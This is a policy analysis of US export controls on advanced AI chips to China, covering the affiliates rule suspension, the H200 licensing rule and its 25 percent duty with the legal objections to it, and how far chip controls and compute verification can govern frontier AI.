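The Entity List traditionally covered only the companies named on it. If a listed Chinese company owned all of an unlisted subsidiary, a US seller could often supply the subsidiary without a license, though it had to watch for diversion to the parent. The affiliates rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any entity owned at least 50 percent by one or more of them (BIS, 2025).

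If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of its customer but couldn't find out how much, it had to investigate further or apply for a license, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If several listed companies together owned half of the customer, the customer was subject to the strictest restrictions on any of them, even if the company under those restrictions had the smallest stake.

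China announced sweeping controls on rare earths about ten days after the affiliates rule took effect. On October 30, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, citing the Financial Times, reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, China would suspend its new rare-earth controls and the United States would suspend the affiliates rule and new port fees on Chinese ships. The White House announced the rule's suspension on November 1, and BIS carried it out from November 10, after the rule had been in force for 42 days.

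Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the suspension one of the administration's key concessions. China also promised general licenses for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) notes that these licenses effectively lifted some controls dating from 2023, so the United States gained more than a return to the situation before the rule.

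In September 2026 Bessent announced that the two countries had extended the truce to January 10, 2027, but BIS did not immediately change its regulations. *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (National Law Review, 2026) warned companies that no official had explicitly confirmed that the extension covered the affiliates rule. BIS published an extension of the rule's suspension on November 9, one day before the rule was due to return.

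According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and put off considering public comments on the rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule is unchanged and will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again. The Treasury Secretary and Chinese negotiators had in effect set the timetable more than six weeks before BIS wrote it into the regulations.

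### What the H200 rule allows

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) states that its January 13 rule followed the President's announcement.

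The rule gives case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit products already on sale. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000, exceeds both. BIS's earlier thresholds for processors did not cover memory bandwidth.

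BIS also limits volume. The total TPP of a chip model that the applicant exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same model shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the model's launch to the application date. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to these US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip sold only in China could not qualify, which discourages companies from designing another special model for that market.

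Applicants must certify that the exports won't delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers. This is hard to prove because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so whether an H200 takes the place of a Blackwell chip depends on what TSMC would have made otherwise.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test at least a sample of every shipment before it leaves the country. The lab checks that the chip's computing power, memory and links to other chips match those stated in the application. It must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.

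The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the applicant must describe the buyer's physical security. The chips may not be used for military or weapons purposes. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list the buyer's intended remote users in China and seven other countries. It must also verify that neither the buyer nor its remote users will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. Many Chinese developers post their weights publicly online. Doing so with a model trained on rented H200s would apparently break this condition, but BIS would have trouble proving which chips had trained the model.

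### How the government collects 25 percent

Trump had announced that the government would receive 25 percent of the H200 sales. The charge comes from a White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which took effect on January 15, the same day as the BIS rule. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* describes the charge as a condition of the rule, but the rule doesn't mention a payment.

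In the proclamation, Trump used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. He imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 and the MI325X. Most H200s come from Taiwan, so a seller would normally ship them straight to China without paying a US import duty. But BIS gives the lenient review only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial.

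The H200 therefore travels from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty, and then to China. US customs law often refunds most of the duty when an importer re-exports goods, which is called *drawback*, but Trump ruled that out for these chips. He also exempted chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, and most other domestic uses from the duty. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the duty as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States.

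### Whether the government may charge for permission

These payments face three main legal objections. The first is ECRA's ban on license fees. Under Section 4815 of the U.S. Code, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. A demand for 15 percent of revenue before BIS will issue a license looks very much like a fee charged in connection with considering the application. The government could answer that the ban covers charges for handling the application, not a condition attached to an approved sale. That reading is possible, but it would let BIS charge any amount for a license as long as applying was free.

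The second objection is that only Congress can impose a tax, and no statute authorized the 15 percent share. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources* also makes it harder to argue that a power to regulate trade includes a power to charge for it. In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Commerce was still working out the legality and mechanics of the arrangement. Trump's account of bargaining over the percentage makes it implausible to describe the share as a voluntary gift from Nvidia, which would not be a tax.

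The H200 charge is easier to defend on both points. It is a customs duty imposed under section 232, and the Supreme Court accepted charges on imported oil under that section in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). Commerce could also argue that an importer owes the duty whether or not it applies for an export license. An opponent would reply that the BIS rule forces the importer to bring the chips into the United States.

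The third objection is that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on the exporter's use of the harbor. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect because it also depends on the value of the goods. But H20s could go directly from Asian factories to China. Chips shipped that way were not exported from any state, so the clause may not have protected them.

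Sending H200s through the United States gave the administration statutory authority for the charge, but exposed it to the objection that the charge is an export tax. The administration can answer that the duty applies when the chips enter the country, before anyone exports them. It also justified the duty on security grounds, stating in the proclamation that the imports threaten national security when they don't help build up the US technology supply chain, and that the duty encourages companies to make chips in the United States.

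In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on cheese made for export, partly because the same tax applied to cheese sold at home. The chip duty, by contrast, exempts most home use and denies a refund on export, so in practice it mainly taxes chips because they are leaving the country. The security reason is also weak for a chip that spends a few days in an American laboratory on its way to China. The objection to the H200 charge is therefore serious, despite the careful drafting.

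Nvidia is the most obvious company to challenge the charge in court, since it would have paid the duty or borne much of its cost. But it needs BIS's goodwill for far larger sales elsewhere. An exporter in that position may choose to pay a 25 percent charge it thinks is unlawful rather than sue and risk losing its licenses, even if it would win the case.

### How many H200s reached China

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties in 21 license applications, about 26 percent of the more than 3.4 million requested. These counts come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee document of November 19, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). According to Business Today, Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, while Tencent got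 all 150,000.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together accounted for about 31 percent of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), former official Chris McGuire calls this "astonishing" and questions whether Commerce did a serious security review. The criticism applies best to Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025. Business Today reports that the other three were not on the list when BIS approved their chips. The Pentagon added them in February 2026, soon withdrew the listing, and restored it in June.

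The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who allege that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Nvidia described a review of more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes. The low approval rate does not disprove the allegation, because BIS could have hurried some applications and still cut others.

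Few of the approved chips had been exported by the summer. On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

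China caused much of the delay. In January, Chinese officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), which cites The Information. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The H200s also passed through the United States so that the US government could collect its 25 percent, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that this route made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities.

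Sales then rose. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to Chinese customers of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this figure may include chips other than the H200. Citing Reuters, it also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

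The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to reconcile:

$2.4 billion ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip

An H200 costs several times that. At $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and Nvidia's licensed sales in the previous quarter were too small to account for the rest. Nvidia may not yet have counted the waiting chips as sales, some may have arrived through other sellers, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. The number of H200s working in mainland China could therefore be in the tens of thousands, far below the number BIS approved.

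On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before then. Three days later, Bessent said the restrictions on Nvidia's older chips did not need to be tightened.

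### What the concessions bought

Supporters see the reversals as ordinary bargaining, in which the government gives up a restriction to get something worth more. The affiliates rule fits this view best, because American carmakers and arms manufacturers need rare earths, and BIS could suspend the rule within days and bring it back without drafting a new one. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) interprets the suspension's phrase "absent a future extension" as a sign that the administration might keep using the rule in negotiations.

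China adopted its broadest rare-earth controls only after the affiliates rule took effect, so the United States used much of its leverage to remove controls that the rule had helped to provoke. Beijing also learned that it could get a US security rule suspended by withholding minerals. It threatened countermeasures after BIS restricted chip rentals in November 2026. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

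Permission to buy chips was a weaker concession in the talks because China discouraged its companies from buying both the H20 and the H200. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, gave a different reason for allowing the sales, arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. In Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security* (2025), Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that H200 sales could keep China dependent "a delusion", since China would build its own industry anyway. China's refusal of the chips supports Baker's view. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

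Huang still defends licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts him with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want them.

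Critics of the reversals object that a security rule loses its justification once the government puts a price on it. A 25 percent charge does not make an H200 less useful to China's military, and if the chip would not help the military, BIS has little reason to restrict it. The administration could reply that risk is a matter of degree, and that small, supervised sales of an older chip may bring enough benefit to justify the risk. The H200 rule has enough technical limits to support that reply. The suspension of the affiliates rule is much harder to defend, because BIS never claimed that the loophole had become less dangerous.

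The administration hasn't treated every control as negotiable. It restricted chip rentals three days before Trump met Xi in November, and the H200 rule left Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial. But according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested to Fox News in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced. Chinese negotiators now have reason to treat the current limit as temporary. They also have reason to doubt that Trump can deliver what he promises, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in early January, a week before the truce expires.

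### Whether allies still cooperate

The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines that American companies don't make. Those governments ask their own companies to give up sales in China for the sake of security, which is harder to defend if the US government lets Nvidia sell chips there in return for a share of the revenue.

The Dutch government faced this problem with the affiliates rule. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech, which was on the Entity List, so the rule would have restricted Nexperia's supplies. According to court documents, US officials had warned the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On September 30, 2025, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions.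 China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. Six weeks after the Dutch intervened, the United States suspended the rule as part of its own deal with China, while the Dutch were still trying to end the dispute.

The Dutch government denied acting because of American pressure and cited its own concerns about how the chief executive was running the company, so the case doesn't prove that the rule caused the intervention. The case still gives allies a reason to wait before taking a risk to support a new US control.

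There is less evidence that allies have stopped cooperating. Australia barred ZTE and Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, a month after BIS lifted its ban on exports to ZTE, because Australian security agencies considered the equipment dangerous. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has publicly withdrawn its controls on chipmaking machines in response to the H20 or H200 sales. The damage is more likely to appear in the next negotiation, when US officials ask the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in China and Dutch officials ask how long Washington will keep its own rule.

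## What these powers can and cannot do to control frontier AI

People who want to govern frontier AI through export controls usually argue along these lines:

1. Building and running frontier AI takes large numbers of advanced chips.
2. The supply of those chips depends on companies and machines that the United States can control.
3. US agencies can detect and stop most evasion.
4. The officials in charge will use this power to reduce the dangers of AI.
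5. The US government can therefore use chip controls to make frontier AI less dangerous.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, is a well-known defense of the claims about chips. It points out that chips are physical objects, which officials can count and withhold, and that very few companies make the best ones, neither of which is true of data or ideas. It also warns that governing AI through chips could concentrate power in the hands of whoever governs it.

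Even if the claims about chips, supply and evasion are each only partly true, they can still support a weaker conclusion. For example, a control that smugglers often evade may still slow a Chinese developer down. The claim about officials is different, because once the President has traded a control for rare earths, it no longer makes anyone safer, even if it could have been perfectly enforced.

### How far a shortage of chips holds a country back

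The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

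Better algorithms can make up for some of this. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still holds, a country with fewer chips can train an equally good model by waiting:

wait = 8 months × log₂(72 ÷ 10) ≈ 23 months

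The researchers thought the halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, which gives a wait of 14 to 40 months. Chinese models have lagged American models by much less than that, an average of seven months according to Epoch AI figures reported by TIME.

One reason is that the calculation treats all of a country's chips as one cluster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to work outside frontier labs, so a Chinese developer's disadvantage against OpenAI need not be sevenfold. A developer that follows others also avoids many failed experiments, because its competitors' papers and products show what works, and it can train on an American model's answers. Customs records may also miss smuggled chips, and they assign rented chips to the country where the data center is.

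A shortage of chips therefore seems to matter more to a developer that wants to reach a new level of performance first than to one that is content to get there half a year later. A shortage also limits how many users a developer can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices in China probably explain some of that difference.

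### What the measured lags show

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is the lag between released American and Chinese models. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index and counts the months between an American model first reaching each level and a Chinese model matching it. The method leaves out models that developers use internally before release. It can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer prepared it for well-known tests.

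Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), put the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, at four to eight months. That figure is evidence about the United States and China only because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The lag in hardware is much longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A developer can partly make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, if it can get enough.

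None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. That would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them, and Epoch AI's average starts in 2023, after BIS introduced the main controls, so it includes no earlier period for comparison. For most of that year, Nvidia could still legally sell China the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek later trained V3. American companies also far outspent Chinese ones, and Beijing discouraged purchases of chips that Washington had approved. The seven-month lag could therefore have come mostly from the spending gap. Even without a lag, the controls might have kept Chinese developers from taking the lead.

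### Whether the United States controls the supply

China can't yet replace the chips the United States withholds. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and without foreign supplies Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Huawei's share can shrink even if its factories expand, because the market is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a manufacturer has to raise its output about sixfold in two years to keep its share.

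The US government does not control this supply alone. The supply also depends on Dutch and Japanese machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, so the US government has to persuade allied governments to keep restricting access to them.

China also controls materials that American manufacturers need. In late November 2026 it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until January 27, 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need Chinese licenses, and a separate ban on sales to US military users remains in force. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks. That gives Washington an advantage in a confrontation, but American companies would also suffer losses.

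### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that they buy time. After the H200 decision, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made this case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington adds that selling American chips to China would do little to hold Huawei back. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, and Beijing can guarantee it customers by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

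Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued the opposite, saying that Huawei "has got China covered" if American companies have to stay away, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?*. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so he has an interest in arguing this, but Huawei's sales are rising quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will hold 86 percent of China's AI chip market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

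These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's. Market share measures who sells chips inside China, and Chinese suppliers could have 100 percent of it while Chinese developers were severely short of computing power. Huang is probably right that the controls bring Huawei customers, but his critics are probably also right that Huawei can't serve them all.

The effect on Huawei also depends on the control. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends buyers to Huawei, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies manufacturing and software as the two bottlenecks. The programs developers need to use Chinese chips have more bugs and poorer documentation than Nvidia's. More customers can help Huawei improve the software by finding bugs, but they can't relieve its shortage of chipmaking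 machines.

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the US controls of 2022, and set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. When Washington later allowed H200 sales, Beijing held them back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The controls have probably made China's existing policy of building its own chips more urgent, and lifting them would not end it.

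The value of the extra time depends on what Americans do with it. Seven months would be enough to find and repair many software flaws before a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that could exploit them, but American companies could also spend those months racing one another.

### How much evasion matters

Smugglers evade the controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's computing power, adding about half to its legal supply. But in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI judges that smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips China would need to come much closer to the large American cloud companies.

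BIS can therefore slow Chinese developers even if it fails to stop a great deal of smuggling. It has less influence over the distillation of American models, because distillation takes far fewer chips than discovering the same methods from scratch, and better inspections of data centers in Malaysia would not detect it.

### Slowing rivals, stopping misuse and restraining American developers

Reducing the dangers of AI can mean at least three things: keeping a rival state behind, keeping criminals and terrorists from using dangerous models, and stopping American companies from building or releasing unsafe ones. Export controls are much better suited to the first than to the other two.

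Slowing Chinese developers makes AI safer if they would use the most capable models more dangerously than American developers would, or if American developers use their lead to be more careful. It doesn't help if the danger comes from systems that no developer can control and an American company builds one first.

Restricting chips does little to prevent misuse, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so a single server can run V3. A criminal group in Europe could download the weights and rent such a server by the hour. Restricting access to a hosted model is more effective, because the developer can close a user's account, but it doesn't affect models whose weights are already public.

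Export law applies even less to training in the United States. If a developer trains a model in Texas with American staff and chips it already owns, nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives any technology. BIS could require licenses for the company's foreign engineers, which might cause serious delays, but it couldn't forbid the training. BIS can therefore regulate less of the world's computing power as American companies keep more of it at home.

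The June letter to Anthropic showed that a control on foreigners can stop an American release, but it did so only because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in time. A developer that already checked citizenship could have kept serving Americans, so other developers now have a reason to introduce such checks. If they do, a similar letter will have much less effect inside the United States.

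The government's domestic powers don't clearly fill this gap. The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense, but it is mainly meant to get things made, not to stop them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the act to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An agency can demand safety tests before it buys a model, but the developer can decline the contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company can lose defense business because of such a designation, and Anthropic challenged its designation in court. None of these measures stopped a model's release to the American public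 as quickly as the export letter did, and the Pentagon was trying to remove a developer's restrictions.

The record since 2025 gives mixed evidence about how officials will use export controls. The rental rule and the Anthropic letter responded to a danger that officials described, whether or not they judged it correctly. But the administration also allowed chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue and suspended the affiliates rule to get rare earths. Trump put off tougher chip limits before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, according to US media reports cited in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Asked about divisions in his administration, he said nobody would want to insult China just before arriving there.

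### Safety conditions in chip licenses

BIS could make export controls serve safety more directly by writing safety rules into the licenses. It already does this in a small way by requiring Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their customers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a broader system in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies would check the identity of customers that rent enough computing power to train a frontier model and report high-risk cases to the government.

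Security conditions fit BIS's existing work best. BIS could require a data center in Malaysia to restrict staff access to model weights, report break-ins and let inspectors examine its servers. A thief who copied the weights would have a finished model without buying the chips to train it, so protecting weights also serves the purpose of the chip controls.

Conditions on the safety of the models would be harder to write. BIS might require an independent laboratory to test any model trained on the licensed chips before its release, but no accepted test shows that a frontier model is safe. BIS's specialists mostly know about chips, machine tools and aircraft parts, though BIS could rely on the judgment of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. A buyer could still object that Commerce was using a chip license to regulate what the buyer later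 published.

A more serious problem is that the leading developers seldom need these licenses. A data center in Texas needs no export license, and an American company can usually have chips delivered to Malaysia without one. A license condition on safety testing would therefore bind a Malaysian company training a modest model but not OpenAI training the next frontier model at home. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would have given BIS influence over many more foreign data centers, but BIS deleted it, and even it didn't cover chips inside the United States.

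Where a license is required, BIS's threat to refuse the next one gives companies a strong incentive to comply with its conditions. New computing capacity doubles about every nine months, so a cloud company that loses access to American chips falls behind its competitors within a year or two. The threat will weaken if Huawei can eventually offer such companies enough chips without conditions.

### Verifying an international limit

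More ambitiously, governments could agree on a limit to AI development and use the chips to check that everyone keeps to it. Yonadav Shavit described how this might work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would recover snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the developer's records accounted for them. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster.

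Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a developer uses 5 percent of a country's registered chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors pick 60 chips at random. The chance that they miss the run entirely is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Sixty chips are enough to detect the run about 95 percent of the time, assuming the snapshots still exist and nobody has tampered with them.

Random inspections can't find chips that nobody has registered, so smuggling matters much more here than it does for slowing a rival down. Suppose a country hid 66,000 H100s, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China, and ran them at 40 percent of their theoretical speed:

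10²⁶ ÷ (66,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 3.8 million seconds, or about 44 days

The hidden cluster could perform enough computation in six weeks to reach the threshold at which BIS once controlled model weights. BIS's export records would help inspectors estimate how many American chips each country should have, but counting Huawei's chips would require access to Chinese factories.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a very strict version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly three times that many operations in 2024, so the limit would prohibit models much weaker than today's best. The draft also restricts some research, because better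 algorithms would make the limit less effective. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, then two years from now a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today.

The United States and its allies could use export controls to support an agreement like this by cutting off chips to a country that broke the limit and offering them to one that accepted inspections. But the purpose of the current controls conflicts with that offer. China would gain little by opening its data centers if Washington still refused to sell it Blackwell chips, but if Washington sold them, it would have to trust the inspectors to notice a secret military project in time.

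The United States would also have to accept inspections itself. It has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power on its territory, so most inspections would take place in American data centers. Export licenses don't give anyone the right to enter those data centers, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. Companies would also want assurances that foreign inspectors couldn't copy their model weights.

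### The US-China dialogue

Talks between the US and China are still far from any such limit. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, both announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of the term "Super Intelligence".

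According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan includes no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue was set for November 27, again within the trade talks, but its outcome is not publicly known.

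The two governments can set up an incident channel without solving the problem of verification, because the channel doesn't depend on counting chips. A limit on training would require counting them, and neither government currently seems to want such a limit. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Several prominent experts in China rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports, modeled on civil aviation. The experts still favored cooperating with the United States on safety.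 Common rules for tests and incident reports therefore look more achievable than a cap on computing power.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). If he is right, a limit that affected only the most powerful models would constrain China less than the United States. That might make the limit easier for Beijing to accept, but it would also give American opponents an argument against it.

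Holding the dialogue within the trade talks lets negotiators offer chips in return for a promise on safety. It also lets them exchange the same chips for soybean purchases, which leaves them less to offer for safety.

### A power exercised by letter

An official who can withdraw an AI model by letter and then approve some of its users can decide which companies and agencies have the most capable models. If those models become essential to business, policing and war, that control gives one department, or one President, a great deal of power. Lutnick exercised it on a small scale in June, when he chose which institutions could use Mythos 5 again. ECRA's exemption from most of the APA would have made his choice hard to challenge.

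The government could favor some companies without meaning to, because officials under pressure tend to approve large firms they already know. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are on BIS's preapproved list for the UAE and can have chips delivered to Malaysia without the license that a local competitor needs. These rules may well increase the companies' share further, but they don't explain the earlier growth, because BIS made them afterward.

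Deliberate punishment would be hard to prove. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter only a few months after its dispute with the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that the dispute led to the letter, and the Amazon report gave Commerce a separate reason to act. But a developer considering whether to refuse a government request can't know whether its next release will face an export restriction, and it may comply for that reason alone.

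Placing so much authority in the President also gives foreign governments one person to persuade. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further chip controls and says Chinese officials should negotiate with the friendlier members of his team. This approach would be less likely to work if changing a control required an act of Congress.

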